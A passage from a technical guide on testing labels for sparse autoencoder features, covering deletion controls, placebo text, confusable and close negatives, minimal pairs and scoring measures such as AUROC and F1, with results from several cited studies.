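Evidence can also be spread over a whole passage. A contract may sound legal because of dozens of words such as "hereinafter", "shall" and "undersigned". Deleting any one of them might lower a "legal language" feature by 2%, no more than deleting a control word would. The graded deletions from ERASER help here. The tester removes growing shares of the marked words and compares each drop with the drop from removing an equal number of unmarked words. Deleting half the words of a contract causes its own problems, so a minimal rewrite in plain English is a less disruptive alternative.

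A feature may keep firing after a deletion because the edit left a cue behind. In "We apologise for any inconvenience caused", a marker might select only "We apologise". The remaining words occur so often in apologies that the model may still represent one. A placeholder such as "[apology removed]" would be worse, because it names what was deleted. A better approach is to replace the whole expression and show the result to someone who has not seen the original. If that person can guess what is missing, the edit was incomplete. The feature might instead respond to the stock phrase and not to apologies at all, in which case its continued firing is real evidence against the label. Testing it on contexts that contain the phrase without an apology can distinguish these two explanations.

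### When a wrong label passes

The simplest way a deletion can mislead is by breaking the grammar. Suppose a feature labelled "obligations" fires on "pay" in "The tenant must pay the rent by Friday". Deleting "must" leaves "The tenant pay the rent by Friday", and the activation falls. But the feature may respond to any verb that follows a modal such as "must", "can" or "might". Replacing "must" with "might" removes the obligation and keeps the grammar. If the feature still fires on "pay", the label is wrong, and the first drop came from the broken grammar.

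Length and position can also mislead. Suppose a feature fires on nouns after the first hundred tokens of a text and is labelled "summaries" because summaries tend to come late. Deleting 30 tokens from the start of a summary moves a noun from position 110 to position 80. The feature stops firing on that noun, and the label appears to pass. Deleting 30 earlier tokens as a control would cause the same drop in activation and expose the mistake. Replacing the evidence with placebo text, which is unrelated text of the same length and format, avoids the shift.

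For each question, Lei and Liu deleted a supporting sentence and, separately, a non-supporting sentence from the same paragraph with exactly the same number of tokens. A measure that reacts only to the amount of missing text would give the same result for both deletions. Only 985 to 1,186 of the 2,414 questions, depending on the model, qualified for such strict matching. In their development data, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63% to 78% of pairs, although one of the two had removed key evidence. A feature's activation is a finer measure than an answer because it can fall by a fifth without reaching zero, but a tester who records only whether the feature still fires will miss such a drop.

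Edited text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data, or "out of distribution". The activation can then change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Researchers have argued for years about how to deal with this.

### The older debate about unfamiliar inputs

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model gave the same answer. In one case, this reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People did much worse on such shortened questions than on the full ones. In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, they deleted "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence hardly changed.

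Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence on inputs outside the training data. They do not blame single-word deletion for the "Broncos" case, since it correctly shows that the model gives the word little weight. However, deleting one word at a time would miss a problem that appears only after several words are removed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found the opposite effect in images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. The original classifier failed largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on. Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after each removal, but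 conceded that this tests a different model from the original. They also warned that accuracy may stay level until the last of several redundant inputs is removed.

Critics soon found cues and biases in the retraining method too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that blurring a map of important pixels usually improved its score, although blurring cannot add information about the model. The shape of the removed region also makes a large difference. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 0.71 after half of each image was removed as scattered pixels, but 0.28 when the half removed was a single random rectangle. For text, this suggests that if the cited evidence is one continuous phrase, the control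 should be a continuous phrase of the same length rather than words picked from all over the text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disputed part of the original argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that for a single trained model, the change to the input is clearly what caused a drop. But the model never learned in training how to treat such an input, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights. The explanation therefore partly reflects those factors, although readers expect it to reflect what the model learned.

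They also compared five ways of removing random words from the input of two text classifiers, using accuracy as a rough gauge of how unfamiliar the altered input was to the model. The two best methods were replacing the words with a mask token and stopping the model from attending to them. On one dataset, with RoBERTa, plain deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the attention change. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse, perhaps because those words add misleading evidence. Adding examples with missing words to the training data improved accuracy on damaged inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between methods. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly fine-tunes models so that masked text becomes normal input.

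Someone checking a label can't train the model, because training would change the internal activity that the feature is part of. They can instead keep the edited text ordinary and try more than one edit. If deletion lowers the activation by 0.9 and two grammatical substitutes lower it by 0.1, the large drop is better evidence about the effect of deletion than about the label. The objection of Hase and colleagues still helps to state the result correctly. The edit did cause the fall, but it is not yet known which part of the edit was responsible.

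### "Identity or Evidence?": a deletion that raised accuracy

*Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) audits benchmarks meant to test whether AI agents reason from biological evidence. The results of one test show how hard it is to interpret a deletion on its own. For each of 286 gene–disease pairs, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 is given the gene, the disease and a dossier of genetic evidence linking them. It has to predict whether a drug programme advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials.

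| What the agent sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 |
| Names, with a note that there is no dossier | 0.836 |
| Dossier, with the names replaced by codes | 0.531 |
| Nothing (always giving the more common answer) | 0.521 |

Deleting the dossier raised accuracy by about five points, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 8.5, but this does not show that the evidence was misleading. Accuracy was also lower with a dossier from another pair, or one with scrambled numbers, than with no dossier. The harm could therefore come from the prompt's length or format, or simply from having a dossier to use. Brilli and Georgila could not determine which.

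The placebos do not prove that the agent ignores content either, because the real dossiers contained little useful information. A simple classifier given 17 genetic measures scored 0.495 on these pairs, below the 0.523 from always guessing the more common outcome. Swapping one nearly useless dossier for another cannot show whether the agent would use a good one, so Brilli and Georgila advise that a placebo should replace real signal.

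The researchers checked separately that the agent could use evidence. When they added a line that stated the right answer 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 0.962. On 96 questions from another benchmark, LitQA2, whose passages do contain the answer, blacking out the whole passage cut accuracy from 0.990 to 0.531. The agent may already have known many of the drug programmes' outcomes. When asked to recall the recorded outcome without a dossier, it gave an answer for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. This is consistent with memory, but it can't establish how the agent reached any single prediction. Hiding the names also removes useful context, so the fall to 0.531 does not measure memory alone.

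All of this concerns agents' answers, and only part of it applies to features. A feature's activation is not a prediction that can be right or wrong, so a deletion can't make it more accurate, and there is no remembered outcome to report. Two warnings do apply to features. A deletion changes content, length and format together, and a placebo is informative only where the measured value could have fallen. In the parcel sentence, the neutral substitute "as you may know" already works as a placebo, and a second apology, such as "which we deeply regret", can be a positive control. If the activation falls with the placebo but holds with the second apology, the apology explains the activation much better than length or grammar does.

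### Gendered words in Bias in Bios

Researchers have also used word deletion to check whether SAE features are as useful as they seem. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on telling professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Gender predicts profession perfectly in the training data but is unrelated to it in the test data. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. One trained on the original data reached 63% accuracy on the test data, compared with 93% for one trained on balanced data.

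In SHIFT, a person inspects the features that most influence the classifier and switches off those that seem irrelevant to the task, which in this case were the ones about gender. Switching off 55 features raised accuracy to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93%. This looked like good evidence that the features capture gender and that people can recognise them.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a much simpler remedy, which is to delete pronouns, possessives and honorifics such as "Mrs" from the biased training data and then train an ordinary probe. A probe trained this way on layer 1 of the model scored 93.7% on the test data. On layer 4, which SHIFT had used, the score was 86.5%, which came close to SHIFT but did not match its best result. The post also reports that, with another model, a probe scored 92.7%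 reading only the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before combining it with its neighbours.

Ten of the 55 features come directly after the embedding layer, so they can respond only to individual tokens. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, almost nine tenths of the improvement from switching off all 55. A person may label such a feature "female" when it fires on the strings "she" and "her". Deleting the pronouns would silence it under either description, and Bias in Bios gives no reason to prefer the broader one. The result does not show that all 55 features are word detectors, since switching off only the other 45 still gave 84%. But for the group on which the classifier did worst, accuracy was 58.5% with those 45 switched off, compared with 72.3% with the ten switched off.

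Marks accepted the criticism in a comment under the post. He said SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, and so might fail wherever word deletion fails. He also noted that SHIFT can reveal an unwanted correlation nobody has noticed, while deletion requires knowing which words to delete. In a separate discussion, Marks concluded from strong simple baselines like this one that the original experiment validates SAEs less than it seemed to, and that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought.

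A test of the "female" label would have to keep the meaning and change the words. One biography in the dataset describes a nurse manager named Alison as "the mother of two". Neither "mother" nor "Alison" is a pronoun, a possessive or an honorific, so the deletion would leave both in place. A feature that tracks gender should still fire on them, while one that only detects "she" and "her" should not.

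## Building a set of confusable negatives

A confusable negative has the words, style or topic that usually accompany a concept, but not the concept itself. This is the reverse of the test proposed for the "female" label, which keeps the meaning and changes the words.

### Silent contexts and contexts without the concept

How a tester chooses negatives determines which mistakes a test can find. Close negatives are examples the tester selects because the feature doesn't activate on them. For confusable negatives, the tester selects examples that lack the concept, without looking at the feature's activation.

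The sentence "We waited at the bus stop" is a close negative for the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and it shows that the label "the word stop" is too broad. It is not a confusable negative for that label, because it contains the word "stop".

Suppose the label is "persistence". The feature fires on "The buses don't stop here after midnight", which has nothing to do with persistence, so the label is wrong. A search for close negatives can't find this sentence, because it only returns texts on which the feature doesn't fire. "Keep going, you're nearly there" shows the opposite error, since it expresses persistence but the feature doesn't fire on it. Someone who collects only texts without persistence will miss this sentence, but a search for close negatives might find it among other pep talks.

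| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Concept present** | Label is right | Label wrongly predicts firing (close negatives can show this) |
| **Concept absent** | Feature fires without the concept (confusable negatives can show this) | Label is right |

Close negatives test whether the feature fires on all instances of the concept, and confusable negatives test whether it fires only on those. The label "the word stop" fails with close negatives but passes with confusable ones because this feature never fires on a text without "stop".

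The rule against looking at the activation keeps testers from discarding texts that could show the label is wrong. Suppose a tester collects 60 texts without the concept, finds that the feature fires on 12 of them, and drops those 12 as unsuitable. The feature fires on none of the remaining 48, so the label passes regardless of what the feature responds to. Testers can still get ideas from the contexts where the feature fires. If many of those contain exclamation marks, a tester can look for other texts with exclamation marks, as long as nobody checks the activation on a candidate before accepting it.

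### Random text and text on the same topic

Random text takes almost no effort to collect and exposes labels that are completely wrong. It is also the only source that shows how often the feature fires in ordinary text. But it rarely exposes a label that is too broad.

Texts on the same topic are nearly as easy to collect. If a feature labelled "persistence" fires on a passage about a marathon runner who refuses to give up, the tester can take a passage about the route or the weather from a different marathon report. A feature that responds to sport will fire on both. The tester has to read the chosen text first, because a marathon report may well mention persistence somewhere.

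Negatives that match a feature's examples in topic can still differ from them in style. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* warns that comparing reasoning text with ordinary text can pick out features that respond to simple words or ways of writing common in reasoning. For such a feature, good negatives have the style of reasoning text but contain no reasoning.

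### Neighbours by sentence similarity

A more systematic method uses an embedding model, which assigns similar vectors to sentences with similar content. The tester ranks a large collection of sentences by their similarity to the firing contexts or to the label. EleutherAI suggested both rankings in 2024 as possible sources of counterexamples.

The same ranked list can provide close negatives, which are the sentences where the feature doesn't activate, or confusable negatives, which are the sentences that human readers judge to lack the concept. Finding confusable negatives takes more work because many of the nearest sentences will be instances of the concept. The ranking also tends to favour sentences on the same topic. The nearest neighbours of "The buses don't stop here" are probably about buses, and few of them will contain "stop" after a word other than "don't".

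Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose close negatives by similarity. They argue that existing methods write labels that are too broad and neglect features with several unrelated meanings. They say similar negatives are more effective at falsifying such labels, and that evaluating with them exposes biases in existing labelling methods. This makes sense, because a method that writes broad labels can look better than a more careful one when the negatives don't resemble the firing contexts.

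Ma and colleagues also use structured labels made up of components, and a tree-based explainer refines them over several rounds. They report that both changes improve the labels. Breaking a label into parts also helps with building negatives. For example, "Stop after don't or won't" has two parts, the verb and the negated auxiliary before it, so a tester can write some negatives that keep only the verb and others that keep only the auxiliary.

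### Neighbours in the dictionary

Features have neighbours of their own. The similarity of two features is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i,d_j)=\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

EleutherAI drew on feature splitting to find counterexamples. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder has several narrow features in place of one broad one. For example, a general "stop" feature might split into features for "don't stop", "bus stop" and "stop sign". The texts on which the last two fire are good negatives for "don't stop" that nobody has to think up.

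Neighbouring features often fire on the same text, so a context chosen as a negative can also activate the feature under test. EleutherAI acknowledged that its method did not fully account for this and put the results in an appendix.

A simple remedy is to use only negatives on which the feature is silent. Delisle and Tan (2026) do this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper mainly about how a few extremely large activations distort the evaluation of autoencoders. For each feature, they collected up to 50 contexts where the feature is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires. They added up to 50 random silent contexts and up to 50 firing ones. Each context consists of the token under test and at most 32 tokens before it, so the judge sees no later text. In nearly every comparison, the labels scored lower against the harder negatives than against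 the random ones.

These contexts were chosen because the feature does not fire on them, so they are close negatives and cannot show the feature firing without the concept. To get confusable negatives from the same source, the tester would take the neighbour's contexts whether or not the feature under test fires on them, and have readers remove those that contain the concept. Overlap between neighbours is then no longer a problem, because the feature firing on a "bus stop" context is the kind of error the test is meant to detect.

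The main finding of Delisle and Tan suggests another precaution. In seven of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounts for more than 93% of the variance in the middle layer's activations. About 1% of the features share the work of representing it, and two such features can have similar decoder directions without having any content in common. If $v$ is the dominant direction and $a_i$ is the squared cosine between $d_i$ and $v$, then two features that point the same way along $v$ get

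$$\sqrt{a_i\,a_j}$$

of their similarity from $v$ alone. With $a_i=a_j=0.3$, that is 0.3 before anything else contributes.

The problem affects few features, but they are often the ones researchers pick out as important. Delisle and Tan matched the 50 most important GPT-2 features from one training run with their nearest counterparts in another. After they removed the dominant direction, the average similarity of the matched pairs was only 0.165. A tester can also remove this direction before looking for neighbours, by subtracting the part of each decoder vector that lies along $v$.

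### The same cue with another meaning

Many cues are words with more than one meaning, so a confusable negative can use the cue word in a different sense. For a feature labelled "apologies", one example is "the sorry state of the building", which contains "sorry" but isn't an apology. For "persistence", the text could mention a persistent cough or a smell that persists. Finding such texts takes a word search and some reading. They separate a word's form from its meaning, which deletion cannot do because it removes both.

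Negatives can also share the style of the text that the label describes. Pep talks and advertisements both tend to address the reader directly and use exclamation marks, so "You've won! Claim your prize today!" is a reasonable negative for "encouragement to keep going".

EleutherAI tried an extreme version that leaves no meaningful context. The researchers selected features whose strongest activations fall on 20 or fewer different tokens. For each of those tokens, they made two nonsense sentences, each made up of that token and 19 random tokens from the vocabulary. They then measured how many of the sentences still activated the feature. In a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 features, a substantial share of those in the early layers did not depend on context.

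If a feature labelled "persistence" fires on "stop" in such nonsense, the label is almost certainly wrong. If the feature doesn't fire, that is much weaker evidence that the label is right, because the model was trained on very little text of this kind and the feature may be inactive for that reason alone.

Ordinary texts that use a word in a second sense have a milder form of this weakness, because the second sense usually comes with a different topic. If a feature doesn't activate on "the sorry state of the building", the reason may be that the text is about buildings, not that it contains no apology.

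### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair keeps everything the same except the concept. The method follows the contrast set, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020 for testing language models. The creators of a test dataset make small changes to its items by hand, usually so that the right answer changes, and then check whether the model's answer changes too. For a feature, the activation takes the place of the model's answer.

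Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, built matched pairs of this kind for image generators to find out whether concepts that developers had tried to erase from a model could still be recovered. For each concept, they wrote pairs of prompts that describe the same scene but differ in one thing, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. They subtracted each feature's activation under the dog prompt from its activation under the cat prompt, which largely cancels out the scene's contribution.

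How well a pair tests a label depends on the counterpart. A feature that responds to pets in general fires for both a cat and a dog, so the difference is close to zero and the label "cats" correctly fails. If the counterpart were a bicycle, the difference would be large and the label would wrongly pass. The counterpart should therefore be very similar to what the label describes but excluded by it, and preferably there should be several, such as a dog, a fox and a rabbit.

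Shi and colleagues also used an automatic evaluator to check that the original model produced the concept from the first prompt and not from its counterpart. But the default limit for the counterpart is the 90th percentile of the counterpart images' scores, so it excludes roughly the highest-scoring tenth regardless of how many counterpart images contain the concept. For a label test, it would be safer to have a reader judge each item separately.

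In text, the difference between the paired examples must also come before the token on which the feature fires, as with control deletions. For the label "encouragement to keep going", the pair "Don't stop, you can do it!" and "Don't stop, you can't park here!" doesn't work if the feature fires on "stop", because the activation there is the same in both. Reversing the order solves this: "You can do it, don't stop!" and "You can't park here, don't stop!"

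Minimal pairs give the clearest results but take the most work. Writing them by hand is slow, and the edited sentence may sound odd or still imply the concept. Using a language model saves time, but in 2024 EleutherAI found models unreliable at writing text that almost contains a concept. Models have improved a great deal since then, though someone still has to check what they write. EleutherAI also suggested replacing a token on which the feature fires with a synonym on which it does not. This is quick and can show that a label describing a group of words is too broad, but the result is a close negative because the synonym is chosen for not making the feature fire.

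### Checking the set

A negative is only useful if it lacks the concept, so people who cannot see the activations should read every item. They get the label and the text and say whether the concept is present. The tester should mix in some real instances, or the readers will soon notice that "absent" is always the right answer.

Mistakes at this stage make a good label look bad. Let $e$ be the share of supposed negatives that do contain the concept, $c$ the feature's coverage, and $f$ the rate at which it fires on texts that truly lack the concept. The rate the tester observes is

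$$f_{\text{observed}}=(1-e)\,f+e\,c$$

Suppose the feature never fires without the concept, so $f=0$, and fires on 80% of real instances. If one in ten negatives actually contains the concept, the feature will appear to fire without the concept on $0.1\times 0.8=8\%$ of the negatives.

Two readers will sometimes disagree about whether a text fits the label. The tester should remove those texts before measuring any activations and report how many there were, because ambiguous texts are closest to the concept and removing them makes the test easier. If readers disagree on a quarter of the texts, the label is probably too vague to test. Labels containing "related to" are likely to have this problem.

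The texts used to test a label should also be separate from those used to write it. Delisle and Tan took the two sets from different articles, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Splitting by article is better than splitting by sentence because two sentences from one article share names, topic and style. Shi and colleagues similarly grouped their prompts into families of scenes and kept each family within a single split.

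The model that wrote the label should not also write the negatives, because an explainer that has overlooked a feature's second meaning is unlikely to think of a test for it. Taking negatives from existing text avoids this problem. Delisle and Tan took a similar precaution with judging by having two language models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, judge each other's labels. For the 100 most important GPT-2 features, the average AUROC against random negatives was 0.470 when Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral judged them, and 0.665 when the roles were swapped. A difference this large is a good reason to repeat a test with a second pair of models.

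Finally, negatives need the same length and cropping as the firing contexts. Chen's rule for fuzzing, which doesn't use the label, shows how much a judge could gain from a difference in format.

### Eight negatives for the "stop" feature

The label under test is now "stop directly after don't or won't". Each sentence in the table includes something that often appears with "don't stop" or "won't stop", but contains neither phrase.

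| Negative | What it keeps | If the feature fires, it may respond to |
|---|---|---|
| "We waited at the bus stop for an hour." | The word "stop" as a noun | Any "stop" |
| "Every driver must stop at the red line." | The verb, after an auxiliary | "Stop" after any auxiliary |
| "She can't stop laughing at the photo." | The verb, after another negated auxiliary | "Stop" after any negation |
| "The buses don't wait here after midnight." | "Don't" and the setting | Verbs after "don't" |
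| "The rain won't end before tonight." | "Won't" and the meaning of "stop" | The idea that something continues |
| "Stop here if you don't know the way." | Both words, in the wrong order | The two words anywhere in a text |
| "Keep going, you are nearly there." | The encouragement | Encouragement in any words |
| "Don't give up now, you can do it." | "Don't" and the encouragement | Encouragement that begins with "don't" |

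The bus sentence forms a minimal pair with "The buses don't stop here after midnight". The photo sentence is most likely to reveal a problem with the label, because the real feature that Gao and colleagues describe also fires on "can't stop". If the invented feature does too, the label is too narrow.

The set excludes two other candidates. "They don't want to stop for lunch" was unclear when the label was "stop after don't or won't", because "stop" does come after "don't", just not immediately. Adding "directly" to the label makes the sentence a clear negative, but it is safer to leave out a sentence that prompted a change to the label. "The noise doesn't stop at night" is still unclear, since one reader may count "doesn't" as a form of "don't" and another may not.

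If the label were "encouragement to keep going", the last two sentences in the table would be instances of the concept and would have to be removed from the set. "The buses don't stop here after midnight", on which the feature fires strongly, would become a negative. Anyone who changes the label therefore has to check every item again.

Eight sentences are enough to show the method but not to measure how often a feature fires without the concept. If the feature is silent on all $n$ negatives, and these are a fair sample of such texts, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of firing is

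$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For eight negatives that is 31%, and for 60 it is about 5%.

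## Scoring the confusable test and reading the result

A confusable test measures the feature's activation on every text. If a judge also reads the texts with the label, the judge makes a prediction for each one. The tester scores the activations and predictions separately because the activations show what the feature does and the predictions show what the label implies.

### Two rates and a ranking score

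The main result for confusable negatives is the firing rate, the share of these texts on which the feature fires. Measuring it needs no judge, because readers have already confirmed that the texts lack the concept. If a "persistence" feature fires on 12 of 60 such texts, the rate is 20%. That is a modest fault if the feature fires on 90% of real instances, but if it fires on only 25% of them, the concept makes almost no difference to whether the feature fires.

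The score for close negatives is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of them on which the judge, going by the label, predicts that the feature fires. The feature's own firing rate is no use here, because the tester chose texts on which the feature does not fire. If the label is "the word stop", a careful judge will predict firing on every text about a bus stop, so the false-positive rate on those texts is 100%.

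Judges can also give each text a score $s$, such as the probability of answering "yes". AUROC then compares every firing context with every silent one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{fires}}>s_{\text{silent}})+\tfrac12 P(s_{\text{fires}}=s_{\text{silent}})$$

The tester computes the score once with random negatives and once with hard ones, using the same label and firing contexts. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.65, much of the higher score came from negatives that were easy to reject.

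### Where to set the threshold

Both rates depend on how much activation counts as firing. In the following invented example, the tester has 50 texts with the concept and 60 confusable negatives, and the feature's highest activation in a large sample of ordinary text is 10.

| Counts as firing | Texts with the concept | Confusable negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
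| Above 1 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Above 4 | 22 of 50 (44%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |

At a threshold of 0, the feature often fires without the concept. At 4, it almost never does, but it misses more than half of the concept's instances. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing these numbers can choose whether the label passes. Fixing a rule beforehand, such as one tenth of the highest activation in ordinary text, is safer. The rates at 0 should be reported too, because weak activations are not always noise. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their features had additional meanings that appeared only at low activations.

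Huang and colleagues set the threshold for firing at 0. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, instead count a fixed share of the highest activations as firing, and choose that share using a small held-out set of neurons. They acknowledge that one share rarely suits all neurons. For a feature active on 0.1% of texts, the "top 5%" would include texts on which it is inactive.

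### Rare concepts and base rates

Suppose one context in 1,000 contains the concept, and the feature fires on 90% of contexts with the concept and 1% of those without it. In a million contexts, the feature fires on 900 of the 1,000 that contain the concept and 9,990 of the 999,000 that don't. Only about 8% of its firings (900 of 10,890) are therefore on contexts that contain the concept.

With $\pi$ for the share of contexts that contain the concept, $c$ for the feature's coverage and $f$ for its firing rate on contexts without the concept,

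$$\text{share of firings with the concept}=\frac{\pi c}{\pi c+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.0009}{0.0009+0.00999}\approx 0.08$$

On a balanced test with 100 contexts of each kind, the same feature fires on 90 instances of the concept and one negative. Now 99% of its firings are on instances, and the balanced accuracy is 0.945.

This share is the feature's precision as a detector of the concept, which the earlier definitions call the label's recall. The same arithmetic applies to the label's precision. If the feature fires in one context in 1,000, and the judge answers "yes" for 90% of firing contexts and 1% of silent ones, only about 8% of its "yes" answers are right.

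For half of the firings to involve the concept, $f$ would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that $f$ is no higher than that, a tester would need to run roughly 3,300 random texts without the concept and see no firings.

The firing rate on confusable negatives can't replace $f$ in this formula, because most text isn't confusable. Suppose that confusable texts make up 0.5% of all text, and the feature fires on 20% of those but never on other text without the concept. Then 47% of its firings involve the concept, whereas setting $f$ to 20% would have given less than 1%. Testers need the rate on confusable negatives to help find out what the feature responds to, and the rate on random text to see how often a user will meet a false alarm.

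### Which measures notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 measures for scoring labels, most of them taken from earlier studies. In their framework, a label is a list that marks which inputs contain the concept, and a score compares this list with the activations. They began with the correct list for a neuron and damaged it in two ways:

- The missing-labels check deletes half of the marks at random, as if the label were too narrow.
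- The extra-labels check adds marks to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the label were too broad.

A useful measure should give the damaged list a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues counted the share of neurons for which the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure passes if this share exceeds 90% in both checks, for real neurons from eight vision and language settings and also for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the shares for real neurons.

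| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Misses broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Misses broad labels |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | Misses broad labels |
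| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% | Misses broad labels |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Misses narrow labels |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Misses narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails both |
| Rank correlation | 64% | 49% | Fails both |

AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off for a "yes" changes. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both have the mark and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. The mean activation difference is the average activation on marked inputs minus the average on unmarked ones. Of the five measures not shown, three fail. The other two, a weighted form of mutual information and a version of AUPRC with the roles of label and neuron swapped, give mixed results.

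Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For example, a label might mark exactly the inputs on which a neuron fires, one in every 1,000. If we add an equal number of wrong marks, recall stays at 1 because the label still covers every firing. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, as it did for the label "year 2000 and 2001", which is too small a drop to count. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and intersection over union from 1 to 0.50, no matter how rare the concept is. When the concept appears in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passes the extra-labels check.

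A good measure can fail when it is computed on the wrong texts. Correlation passes Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on the whole dataset, but fails on a sample of 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. They think this is why Huang and colleagues found mediocre F1 scores for labels that had done very well in OpenAI's top-and-random scoring.

Passing both checks is only a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared the measures on neurons with a known concept, mostly those in a model's final layer. They scored every neuron with the right label and with many wrong ones, then calculated how well each measure ranked the right pairs above the wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). AUROC scored 0.77, and correlation on top-and-random texts scored 0.66. These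 neurons may differ from those in the middle of a network, where researchers need the labels most.

Random extra marks are also a crude imitation of a broad label, because a real one adds related inputs, such as other animals when a dog neuron is labeled "animals". But Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly identical results when they used real broader categories.

AUROC with random negatives should therefore not be the only score. A tester can either compute F1 or AUPRC on a large sample in which the concept and the feature are as rare as in ordinary text, or keep AUROC and choose harder negatives. If half of the negatives contain "stop", a judge that follows the label "the word stop" cannot tell that half from the firing contexts, and its AUROC falls to 0.75. This score depends on the share of such negatives, so AUROC scores from different sets of hard negatives are not comparable.

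### Random and hard negatives in eight models

Delisle and Tan measured the difference for SAE features in eight models. Their hard negatives are close negatives from neighbouring features. The table shows the average AUROC for 100 randomly selected features per model. In the first pair of columns, Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral judged them; in the second pair, they swapped roles.

| Model | Random (Mistral judges) | Hard (Mistral judges) | Random (Qwen judges) | Hard (Qwen judges) |
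|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

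The score falls in every row, on average from 0.79 to 0.68 with Mistral as judge and from 0.76 to 0.68 with Qwen. Replacing the random negatives with hard ones therefore removes about 39% of the labels' apparent advantage over chance with Mistral and about 30% with Qwen. Gemma-2-9B has the best score in the first column, but with hard negatives it is level with Llama-3.1-8B and slightly behind GPT-2.

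Hard negatives can also change a paper's conclusion. Delisle and Tan propose training autoencoders on activations from which they have removed the dominant direction. For the 100 most important GPT-2 features, with Qwen as judge, this raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.715 against random negatives but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 against hard negatives. The new method still did much better in most other comparisons for the models it was meant to help, including GPT-2 with Mistral as judge. But testing only against random negatives would have made the gain for GPT-2 look more certain than it is.

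### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses several measures to score how well a label matches its feature, and three of them concern the input.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts from the label alone, and the tester compares the feature's activations on them with those on random natural text. The score is essentially

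$$|2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1|$$

where AUROC is now the chance that a text with the concept activates the feature more than one without it. The absolute value lets the measure handle neurons that express a concept through negative activations. An SAE feature has no negative activations, so a tester should check the sign, because an AUROC of 0.1 gets the same score as 0.9.

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural text. Puri and colleagues sample 500 texts, 50 from the strongest activations and the rest from several lower bands. A language model rates the concept in each text as absent, partly present or clearly present, and they discard the middle group.

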